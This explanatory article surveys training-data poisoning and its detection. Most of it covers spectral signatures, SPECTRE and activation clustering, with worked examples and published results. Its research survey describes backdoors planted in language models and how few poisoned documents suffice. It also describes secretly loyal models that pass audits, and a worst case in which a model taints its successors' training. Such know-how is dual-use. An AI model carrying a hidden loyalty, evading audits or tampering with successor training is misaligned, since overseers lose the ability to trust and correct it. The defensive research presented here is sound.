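# Detecting poisoned training data by clustering activations, embeddings and claims

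## What is poisoned training data, and why look for it in groups?

Poisoned training data is training data in which someone has planted examples to change what the finished model does. Each planted example is a *poison*, which may be an image, a question with its answer, or a whole web page. Language models are vulnerable because developers train them on large amounts of public text, and anyone can add to public text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea's first appearance in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers, where digital stickers on pictures of stop signs led the trained network to misread signs with a sticker.

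A defender can search the data before training or examine the model afterwards. Attackers rarely plant just one poisoned example, because they need many that push the model the same way. These examples should resemble each other in some respect and differ from the rest of the data. Some searches therefore look for such groups, which might work even if the defender doesn't know what the attacker wanted.

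### A small example

Suppose a company trains a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It has 1,000 training reviews, 500 with each label, but an outsider planted 50 of the positive ones. These 50 are lukewarm reviews that all contain the same rare word. The trained program sorts ordinary reviews as well as it would have without them, but it calls a scathing review positive if the review contains the rare word. This planted behaviour is a *backdoor*, which appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the *trigger*. (Some poisons have no trigger and shift the model's behaviour on all inputs.) The *attack success rate* is the share of test inputs on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour. If the program calls 180 of 200 scathing reviews positive once the word is added, the rate is 90%.

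The *poison fraction*, written ε, is the share of poisoned examples among those the defender examines together. Here it is 5% for the whole set but 10% for the reviews with a positive label, so narrowing the pool to those reviews first helps the defender.

To look for a group, the defender needs a way to measure how similar reviews are. Each layer of the program encodes a review as a list of numbers, called the review's *representation* or its activations. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and a *cluster* is a set of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. An *embedding* is also a list of numbers, but it comes from a separate encoder that wasn't trained on the suspect data. In the example, the poisoned program has learned to react to the rare word, so its representations may well set the 50 reviews apart. The separate encoder hasn't learned that reaction and may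 arrange the same reviews by genre or tone.

Suppose the defender's method flags 60 of the 500 reviews with a positive label, and 40 of the 60 are poisons. The *detection rate*, the share of poisons flagged, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate*, the share of clean examples flagged, is 20 out of 450, or 4.4%. That is a good result for a thousand film reviews, but at the same false-alarm rate the method would discard about 440,000 of ten million clean web pages.

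### Judging one document and judging a set

Most filters, whether programs or people, score documents one at a time. Suppose the rare word appears in one ordinary review in a thousand. A reader who sees it once has no reason to suspect poisoning. But in 500 ordinary reviews it should appear 0.5 times on average, and in these 500 it appears 50 times. A filter has to count across the set to find this excess, however carefully it reads each review.

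The same holds for differences too faint to see in any one example. If each poison moves the representation slightly in one shared direction, while ordinary reviews vary a great deal, the variation hides the shift in any single review. Averaging over *n* independent poisons reduces the variation by a factor of the square root of *n* but leaves the shift unchanged, so with 50 poisons the variation is about seven times smaller. However, the defender does not know which 50 to average. Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, try to recover the group from the representations alone, without knowledge of the trigger.

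Reading documents one at a time can miss poisoned data completely, because harmful data doesn't have to contain anything that reads as harmful. In research from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a "student" model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, even though a reader would find no reference to owls in them. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. This result doesn't show that a group method would do better, since a set of poisoned documents can look as ordinary as each document in it.

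### Documents about AI as possible poison

The rare word in the film reviews is a crude way to poison training data. A language model can also pick up behaviour from plain statements, including statements about AI systems. An *AI-behaviour document* is any text that describes how an AI system acts, whether it is a report, fiction, a discussion or documentation.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives a harmless example. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model, on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training data contained no examples of it doing so. The researchers then questioned the model in English, under Pangolin's name, and checked whether it replied in German. They ran similar checks for the other six chatbots. When the training data repeated a single description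 of each chatbot 300 times, the model behaved as described in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. When the data contained 300 different paraphrases of each description, the model behaved as described in 17% of cases.

Seventeen per cent is modest, and GPT-3 is far behind current models. The finding about paraphrase matters more for detection. The claim took hold because its wording varied across the documents. That variety also defeats a search for repeated text, since the documents shared little besides the claim.

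Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect at a larger scale, in models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that they trained from scratch. They added synthetic documents about AI systems, making up about 1% of the training text, and then asked the models to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in several thousand scenarios. Misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% when the documents showed AIs misbehaving, and fell to 9% when they showed AIs behaving well. The documents did shape the models' behaviour, but the harmful effect was limited. The rise to 51% appeared only on scenarios that the planted documents covered; on other scenarios the rate stayed at 40%. After the usual further training for assistants, the model with the bad examples chose misaligned actions *less* often than the model without them, although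 Tice and colleagues report that the harm lasted under some other schedules of exposure.

In the same study, a deliberately broad filter for text about AI and about menacing non-human minds flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data before anyone had planted any documents. Planted documents on these topics would therefore sit among many others.

### Why a hidden loyalty is the worrying case

A chatbot that answers in German is harmless, but researchers worry that the same route could lead to a *secret loyalty*. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive at an AI company. Secret loyalties vary in how often they are active, from only when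 a password is given to every conversation, and in what the model then does, from producing one fixed output to doing whatever it predicts will help the principal most. A loyalty with a single password and a fixed output is close to an ordinary backdoor, but one that is broad in both respects has no fixed trigger or output for a defender to search for.

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, labels as rough, describes the worst case. A company hands most of its AI research to a model with a hidden loyalty. The model tampers with the training of its successors so that they share the loyalty, and eventually every advanced system the company runs serves the same principal. According to the note, this danger begins when AI matches human experts in AI research.

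Nobody has planted a broad loyalty in an experiment, but narrow ones have been planted. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models of three sizes to favour one politician when a user already held certain extreme views, and to behave normally otherwise. The planted behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Auditors then questioned the models using five techniques. They found nothing when they did not know whom the models favoured, and even when they knew, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time.

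Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how concerning individual training conversations were, and the highest ratings did pick out poisons. The ratings became less precise as the poison fraction fell from 12.5% to about 3%, but the trained model still acquired the loyalty. The poisons were also easy to recognise because they showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts. If an attacker spread the same loyalty over milder documents, it would be much harder to detect by reading them one at a time. In a summary of their paper *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues say that inspecting the content of training data is not enough by itself, because traits can pass through data that looks innocuous.

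### How few poisons are enough

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

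The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The effect was much the same across sizes, even though those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model of 8 billion parameters to drop its refusals after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

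Gibberish is about the easiest backdoor behaviour to plant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the team chose it partly because they could measure it directly in a freshly pretrained model. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

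Later work suggests that the figure of about 250 documents applies only to the behaviour tested in the earlier study. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents, models that run commands on a user's computer. They found that the backdoor survived clean post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining text, roughly half a million documents, was poisoned. In their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, it fired at least once in 32 attempts on about 92% of test prompts. With only 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate after post-training was zero at every model size they tried. Poisons that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose also worked far better than those that demonstrated it in sample dialogues, so documents that share a claim are a more pressing target for detection than the gibberish used in the earlier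 study.

Success sometimes depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found this in *Phantom Transfer* with a different kind of poison, which shifts a model's sentiment. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, saw both patterns with a harmless habit of answering Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the model learned the habit however much clean data they added, up to 400,000 examples. With 500, more clean data weakened the habit, and at 100,000 clean examples, cutting the number of poisoned examples from 500 to 400 eliminated it.

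The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor through post-training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used public web discussions to plant a preference for one entity over another, and found that larger models kept less of it. About 40% of the effect survived instruction tuning at 65 million parameters, and under 15% at 1.3 billion. The studies differ in the planted behaviour, the model sizes and the post-training, so neither is a reliable guide to the largest models.

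If a small fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, poison becomes harder to find as the corpus grows. If 250 documents suffice, a corpus ten times larger has a tenth of the poison fraction. In the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate would discard about 6,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one, even if it caught all the poison. A method that looks for groups can avoid this problem if it can first narrow the pool, as the labels did for the film reviews. Image datasets come with such labels, but most web text doesn't. The planted documents may also share a claim but no rare word. Can the methods that found groups of poisoned images also find groups of documents that push the same claim?

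## How do spectral signatures find poisoned examples?

A group of poisoned examples that differs from the clean ones stretches the cloud of points in one direction. The spectral method finds the direction in which the points vary most, then removes the examples furthest from the center along it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the method for image classifiers, where every training image has a label, so the defender can examine one label at a time.

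### Covariance and its top direction

The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. A representation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so describing how a set of representations spreads out takes a *covariance matrix*, a table with one row and one column for each of those numbers. The diagonal holds each number's variance across the set, and the other entries measure how much two numbers rise and fall together.

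This table is enough to work out the variance along any direction, including slanted ones. The variance along a line through the centre of the cloud is the variance of the points' positions after each point is moved to the nearest place on the line (its *projection*). The line with the largest variance is the *top direction*. If the points form a cigar shape, the top direction runs along its length. The variances along this direction and the next-longest ones at right angles to it make up the *spectrum* of the matrix, which gives the method its name.

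### The algorithm

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poisons included.
2. Take all the training examples with one label and record the network's representation of each.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average from each of them.
4. Find the top direction *v*. In practice this is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
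5. Score each example by its squared projection, ((r − r̄) · v)², where r is its representation and r̄ is the average.
6. Remove the share 1.5ε with the highest scores. After doing this for every label, train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The method squares the projection because the defender doesn't know at which end of the direction the poisons lie. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need an upper limit for ε. The factor of 1.5 allows for error but causes the method to discard more clean examples. If the limit is 5%, the method discards 7.5% of every class, including classes with no poison. It always finds a top direction and removes something, so a defender can't use it to determine whether a dataset contains poison.

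### Why a group of poisons stretches the data

In a clean class, the top direction reflects an ordinary difference, such as genre among the film reviews. The method works only if the poisoned examples add enough variance to turn the top direction towards themselves. A short calculation gives the amount they add.

Let Δ be the difference between the average clean representation and the average poisoned one. The average of the whole pool lies on the line between these two averages, nearer to the clean one because clean examples are more numerous. The clean average is a distance ε‖Δ‖ from it, and the poisoned average is (1−ε)‖Δ‖ from it on the other side. With 5% poison and a gap of 10 units, for example, the distances are 0.5 and 9.5. To get the extra variance, square each distance and weight it by the size of its group:

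(1−ε) · ε²‖Δ‖² + ε · (1−ε)²‖Δ‖² = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²

This is the variance that the gap adds along the line between the averages. It adds none at right angles to that line. In matrix form, if C is the covariance of the clean examples and P that of the poisons, the covariance of the pool is

(1−ε)C + εP + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variation within each group, and the third is the spectral signature. The signature grows with the square of the gap and roughly in proportion to ε, so rarer poisons have to lie further away to produce an equally large signature.

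Tran and colleagues give a condition under which this works. They assume that ε is below one half and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, then for some cut-off along the top direction, less than a share ε of the clean examples score above it and less than a share ε of the poisons score below it.

If σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages must be at least 6/0.05 = 120, so the averages must lie at least about 11σ apart. A gap of 11σ adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120 = 5.7 to the variance along Δ, while ordinary variation contributes at most 1 in any direction. The top direction must therefore point within about 25 degrees of Δ. Along that direction, the clean average lies about 0.5σ from the centre of the pool and the poisoned average about 9.5σ. By Chebyshev's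 inequality, which holds for data of any shape, at most 5% of a group can lie more than about 4.5σ from the group's own average. A cut-off at about 5σ from the centre therefore puts roughly 95% or more of the clean examples on one side and roughly 95% or more of the poisoned examples on the other.

In the worst case, the guarantee allows a cut-off that would catch about as many clean examples as poisons. There are 19 clean examples for every poison, so 5% of the clean examples is about as many as 95% of the poisons. The required distance also grows as poisons become rarer, reaching about 24σ when they make up 1% of the data, which is a serious problem for web-scale corpora.

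However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when the averages lie only 6σ apart. Chebyshev's inequality covers even the worst-case distribution, and real representations are usually better behaved. Tran and colleagues also call the choice of constants "somewhat arbitrary".

### Results on images

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. They took images of one class, added a small mark as the trigger, and put them into the training set labeled as another class, the target class. They planted either 250 or 500 of these images, which they call 5% and 10% poison because the target class has 5,000 clean images.

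Across 18 attacks with 500 poisons each, the method left at most 7 poisons in the data, and in 11 attacks it left none. With 250 poisons, it left none in half of the attacks. The retrained networks classified ordinary images as well as before, with 92% to 93% accuracy, and showed the planted behaviour about as rarely as a network trained on clean data. In one group of attacks on the cat class, the attack success rate was around 8% after cleaning, but a clean network also mistook about 8% of the marked test images for cats.

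The weakest result came from an attack on the bird class with 250 poisons, 57 of which remained after the removal. The attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. Tran and colleagues count a backdoor as fully learned only when it works about 90% of the time, so this one was only partly learned. The network therefore probably reacted less strongly to the trigger and separated the poisons less from the clean images, which made them harder to find. Since even 250 poisons had only partly planted the backdoor, the remaining 57 were probably too few to plant it again.

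The signature appears in the singular values, which measure the spread along each direction. Planting marked planes among the birds raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, and planting marked cars among the cats raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. The second and third values rose much less, as expected if the poisoned examples add spread mainly in one direction.

The same measurements allow a rough check of the separation condition. The poisoned examples shifted the average of the bird class by 6.2 units. If there were 500 of them, the clean and poisoned averages were about 68 units apart. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 along their top direction, so the condition would require a gap of at least 137, about twice the estimated gap. The method still removed nearly all the poisoned examples in attacks of this size.

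The same calculation failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels, because the change a small mark makes to an image is far smaller than the ordinary differences between two photographs of birds. Training amplifies the mark because it predicts the label by itself, so responding to it strongly helps the network fit the training data. The method therefore works only on a model that has already learned the backdoor. Tran and colleagues also tried two weaker statistics on the learned representations, the length of each representation and its projection onto a random direction, but the clean and poisoned images overlapped considerably on both.

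Ordinary variance could hide the signal in a more varied class. To test this, the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and repeated the attacks. The method removed every marked car from the pets class in all eight runs. When they planted marked pets among the cars instead, at most 6 remained. Combining two kinds of animal is a mild test, though, because a collection of web pages covers a much wider range of subjects.

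Too much poison also makes the method less accurate. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) used the same photographs and poisoned 1%, 5% and 10% of the entire training set. Because all the poisons carried one label, they made up 9%, 33% and 50% of that class. The method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen poison above a randomly chosen clean image, was 0.934, 0.811 and 0.545, where 0.5 is chance. At the highest rate the method did barely better than chance, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of test images.

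Tamang doesn't explain this failure, but the calculation above suggests a reason. When half the class is poison, the centre of the pool lies midway between the clean and poisoned averages. Both kinds of image are then equally far from the centre, and a squared score, which ignores direction, can't separate them. The milder fall from 0.934 to 0.811 comes mostly from how Tamang measured detection. Tamang ranked each image within its own class and then compared the poisoned images with clean images from all ten classes, so some clean images always rank near the top. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 0.96 and 0.85 at the two lower rates.

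### SPECTRE: rescaling the clean variation first

Spectral signatures can also fail when poisoned examples are few but still effective. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoor planted with 125 marked images that worked 63% of the time. The 2018 spectral signatures method removed none of the 125 and discarded clean images instead. After the network was retrained, the backdoor worked 83% of the time.

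Hayase and colleagues trace such failures to the uneven spread of clean data. Suppose the film reviews vary widely by genre, with a standard deviation of 10 units, but very little in how the program reacts to the rare word, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 5% of the reviews are poisons that lie 8 units away in that second direction. Although this gap is eight standard deviations wide, it adds only 0.05 × 0.95 × 64 ≈ 3 to the variance there, for a total of 4. The variance by genre is 100, so the top direction is genre, and the method removes reviews of unusual films.

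The remedy is *whitening*, which divides the data along each direction by the clean data's standard deviation in that direction. This reduces the variance by genre to 1 but leaves the variance along the poisoned direction at 4, so the poisoned direction now has the most variance.

The defender doesn't have the clean data on its own. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the whole pool would divide the poisoned direction by its inflated standard deviation of 2, leaving every direction with the same variance, so only an example's total distance from the centre could mark it out. SPECTRE therefore uses *robust* estimation, which aims to recover the mean and covariance of the clean majority despite the poisons. The estimator compares the data with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and repeatedly discards the examples that fit it worst, until the rest fit well enough.

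The number of examples needed for robust estimation grows at least with the square of the number of dimensions. The representations in these tests had 4,096 dimensions, and each class had only about 5,000 images, so SPECTRE first reduces the data to its top *k* directions, with *k* up to about 100. A small *k* can leave out the direction that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, while a large *k* includes directions where the clean data are far from Gaussian. SPECTRE tries each value of *k* and keeps the one that makes the suspected examples stand out most from the rest. It picks the target class the same way, and did so correctly for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

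SPECTRE's last change is to the score. The 2018 method scores examples along one direction, but varied poisons may spread their signal over several. SPECTRE adds up an example's squared positions along all the remaining directions, with more weight on directions where the whitened data still vary most. A parameter α sets how steeply the weights rise. At 0 all directions count equally, and at infinity only the top one counts. Hayase and colleagues used 4 throughout. In one test with 500 poisons, this score left none in the data, while scoring by the top direction alone left 118 even after whitening. SPECTRE then removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisons, as before.

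The table gives the results for a trigger of one pixel, with marked trucks planted in the deer class.

| Poisons planted | Attack success, no defence | Removed by the 2018 method | Attack success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |

Hayase and colleagues also tested SPECTRE with parts left out. With 250 poisons, it removed 131 without whitening, 203 when whitening used the ordinary covariance, and 249 when it used the robust covariance estimate. With 125 poisons, it removed 0, 51 and 124 respectively. Most of the gain therefore comes from whitening, and the covariance estimate has to be robust when poisons are rare.

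The 2018 method left 147 poisoned examples in the training data here, but never more than 57 when Tran and colleagues tested it with 250. The two studies used different networks, triggers and classes. The choice of classes alone can make a large difference. When Hayase and colleagues planted 500 one-pixel poisons in each of nine other pairs of classes, the 2018 method removed between 195 and 491, depending on the pair. SPECTRE removed at least 493 in every pair, although it failed in some harder tests. It still needs labels, a network trained on the poisoned data, and an estimate of how much poison to expect.

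### Which settings matter for models of code

The spectral signature method needed changes to work on source code, which is more like documents than photographs are. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, planted backdoors in networks that predict a function's name from its code. The trigger was a piece of code that never runs. Scoring examples on only the top direction didn't work well, so they used the top *k* directions.

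The choice of representation mattered just as much. Simple word counts failed to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones, and so did the network's first layer, which turns each word of code into numbers before the network relates it to the other words. For a network that takes in code as a sequence of words, the output of the encoder (the part that condenses the input) separated them well. For a second network, which takes in code as a tree, the encoder output failed, and only the vectors passed to the part that produces the answer worked. A defender with an unfamiliar model can't know in advance which layer to use.

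Later researchers mostly copied one set of defaults from this work, scoring examples on the top 10 directions and removing 1.5 times the expected share of poison. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested these defaults in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. Their models wrote short descriptions of Python functions, and the backdoor made a model give one fixed, reassuring description whenever the trigger appeared. The trigger was either the same in every poisoned example, drawn at random from a set of templates, or adapted to the surrounding code. They tested each kind of trigger with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and all nine attacks succeeded every time when there was no defence.

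Le and colleagues tried 28 versions of the method against each attack. They varied the number of directions (from 1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%). They then retrained the model and measured the attack success rate again, which is a more demanding test than counting the poisoned examples removed.

The defaults often did badly. Against the template trigger at 5% poison, they left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best version reduced it to 4%. At 10% poison, even the best version left it at 99%. Le and colleagues count the defaults as suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, although their results show a lower success rate for the best version in only five. They picked the best version by retraining and testing every one, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

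The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. At 1% poison, the attack's average success rate was 11% against versions with 10 or more directions and 98% against those with three or fewer. This fits the formula for added variance, by which the same gap adds about a fifth as much variance at 1% poison as at 5%. The poisoned direction is then likely to rank below several ordinary ones, and a score based on the top three misses it. At 5% and 10% poison, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error. At 1%, every version removed at least ten times as many examples as there were poisons, so most of the examples removed were clean.

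The other settings had smaller or less consistent effects. Removing 15% of the data rather than 10% lowered the average success rate from 78% to 67% and barely reduced the quality of the descriptions. CodeBERT's representations worked better against the fixed and template triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against the adapted one, but the results varied widely.

Le and colleagues recommend using many directions when the poison fraction is low and three or fewer when it is high, so the defender has to estimate the fraction. They suggest comparing the model's test score with published results, because their models scored far above the usual level when 10% of the data was poisoned and the test data contained the same share of poison. On clean test data the difference was negligible, so the comparison helps only if the defender's test data comes from the same tainted source.

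They also recommend comparing versions of the method by the share of the remaining data that is clean, rather than by the detection rate, which researchers usually report. The same detection rate can leave very different amounts of poison behind. In a set of 100,000 examples, a detection rate of 90% leaves 1,000 poisons if 10% of the examples were poisoned, and 100 if 1% were. Across all the tests, the ranking of versions by clean share had a correlation of 0.76 with their ranking by actual protection, compared with 0.31 for the detection rate. Both measures require knowing which examples are poisons, so they are for experiments with planted data.

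Le and colleagues also ran a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model for code with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1% poison. Raising the number of directions from 10 to 50 lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for the template trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adapted trigger, but the rate stayed at 100% for the fixed trigger. In the two cases that improved, the amount of poison left in the data barely changed, so the gains may come more from chance in retraining than from better detection.

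## How does activation clustering find them?

Spectral signatures ranks the examples in a class but can't show whether the class contains any poison. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and then tests whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) and tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews.

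### Same label, different reasons

In the film-review example, the program labels ordinary reviews positive because of their praise, but it labels the planted ones positive because of the rare word. Chen and colleagues build on this difference. A clean example gets its label from features typical of its class, while a poisoned example gets the same label from the trigger combined with features of the class it came from, its *source class*. The activations that lead to that label should therefore differ.

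The method looks for the difference in the last hidden layer, just before the output. On the digits, detection improved when Chen and colleagues used this layer alone. They suggest that earlier layers encode low-level features of the input, which have little to do with poison and may only add noise.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then sorts these activations by the class that the network predicts. A network that has learned the backdoor predicts the target class for the poisoned examples, so their activations are sorted together with those of the clean examples of that class.

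The defender then reduces each representation to about ten numbers, because groups are hard to find in hundreds of dimensions, where most pairs of points are about equally far apart. Chen and colleagues used *independent component analysis* (ICA) and got roughly equal results with 6, 10 and 14 components. They found that ICA worked better than principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance, as spectral signatures does. They don't explain why, but ICA looks for directions along which the data least resemble a bell curve. A direction that separates two clumps fits that description, even if the data vary more with ordinary differences such as genre.

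### Splitting a class with k-means

*k-means* is a standard algorithm for dividing points into k groups. It starts with k centres, often picked at random, and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats both steps until no point changes group. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres. The result can depend on the starting centres, so people usually run the algorithm several times. Chen and colleagues set k to 2, which makes it *2-means*, and found it faster and more accurate than three other clustering methods.

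2-means is closely related to the spectral method. It seeks the split with the least variance within the groups, which is also the split with the most variance between them, because the pool's total variance is fixed. If one group holds a share w of the points and the groups' averages are ‖Δ‖ apart, the variance between the groups is w(1−w)‖Δ‖². When the split separates the poisons from the clean examples exactly, w equals ε, and the variance between the groups is ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², the same quantity that makes up the spectral signature.

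2-means can still split a class along ordinary variation instead of separating the poisons. Cutting a single bell-shaped cloud through the middle accounts for about 64% of its variance in that direction, so 2-means always gains something by halving a clean class. Suppose the poisons lie 10 standard deviations from the clean examples. If they make up 10% of the class, the gap adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 to an ordinary variance of 1, so separating them accounts for 90% of the variance in their direction. ICA usually rescales its components to equal variance, so the two percentages are comparable, and 2-means should find the poisons. If they make up only 1%, the gap adds 0.99 and separating them accounts for about 50%. 2-means would then do better by halving the clean examples, leaving the poisons mixed in with them.

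### Three tests for whether a group is poison

2-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a further test. Chen and colleagues propose three.

Comparing *relative size* takes the least computation. Clustering tends to split a clean class roughly in half, but it splits a poisoned class into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. A defender who expects at most 20% of any class to be poison would flag a group that holds less than 20% of its class.

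The *silhouette score* measures how well two groups fit the data. For each example, a is its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the members of the other group. The example's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1, so an example with a = 4 and b = 5 scores (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. The score of the split is the average over all examples. A high average suggests that the class consists of two groups, and the defender then treats the smaller one as poison.

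*Exclusionary reclassification* takes more work. The defender removes a suspect group, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed examples. Let l be the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their training label, and p the number it assigns to the other class it predicts most often. If l/p is below a threshold, by default 1, the defender treats the group as poison.

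Suppose the defender removes the 50 planted film reviews and trains a new program on the rest. The remaining reviews don't contain the rare word, so the new program classifies the planted ones by their tone and might label 10 positive and 40 negative. The ratio is 10/40 = 0.25, so the group counts as poison. If the defender instead removed 200 ordinary positive reviews, the new program might label 180 positive and 20 negative, a ratio of 9. The test relies on the planted labels being wrong. If the poisons were ordinary positive reviews with the rare word added, the new program would give them the same labels and the group would pass the test.

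### Results on digits, signs and reviews

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added a small mark to some images and labelled each one as the next digit. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method put 99.97% of the images in the right group. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisons found with the share of flagged images that are poisons, was 99.96%. The results were nearly the same with 15% and 33% of the data poisoned.

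At 10% poison, clustering the raw pixels in the same way gave 58.6% accuracy and an F1 score of 15.8%, close to the 50% and roughly 17% expected from flagging half the images at random. As with the spectral method, the signal comes from training. But at 33% poison, raw pixels reached 90.8% accuracy, probably because a third of each class then showed a different digit, which is visible without any training.

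The poisons in the traffic-sign test were stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The method separated the poisons perfectly when they made up 15% or 33% of the data in question. At 10% or less, Chen and colleagues could not plant the backdoor. In the film-review test, they added a made-up word to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method again found every poison and flagged no clean reviews.

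These scores are excellent, but the problems were fairly easy. Even the rarest poisons, in the film-review test, made up about 9% of their class, well above the level at which the earlier calculation predicts trouble.

The table compares the three tests on five of the ten classes that Chen and colleagues examined, with and without poison.

| Class | Smaller group, poisoned | Smaller group, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | l/p, poisoned | l/p, clean |
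|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
| Speed limits | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Comparing the sizes of the two groups works when poison is a small minority. But the smaller group held 29% of the poisoned warning signs and 30% of the clean 4s, so size alone barely distinguished these cases.

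Activation clustering can miss poisons when they are no longer a minority of their class. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, Tamang flagged the smaller group only if it held at most 35% of its class. This rule caught 92% of the poisons when they made up 9% of the target class, and 96% when they made up 33%. When they made up half the class, it flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs. 2-means may still have separated the poisons in those runs, but the size rule would have discarded the result. The rule also raised false alarms on clean photographs in two of five runs.

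The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap, ranging across all ten classes from 0.09 to 0.33 with poison and from 0.07 to 0.11 without it. Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15. A cut-off of 0.10 would flag three clean classes that scored 0.11, while 0.15 would miss at least three poisoned ones. They recommend using trusted clean data to find the normal score for each class, but that would not have helped with the warning signs, which scored 0.09 with and without poison.

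This happened even though 2-means had separated the poisoned warning signs perfectly. The class covers many kinds of sign, from pedestrian crossings to road dips, so its members probably lie almost as far from each other as from the poisoned images. A low silhouette score therefore doesn't mean the split is wrong.

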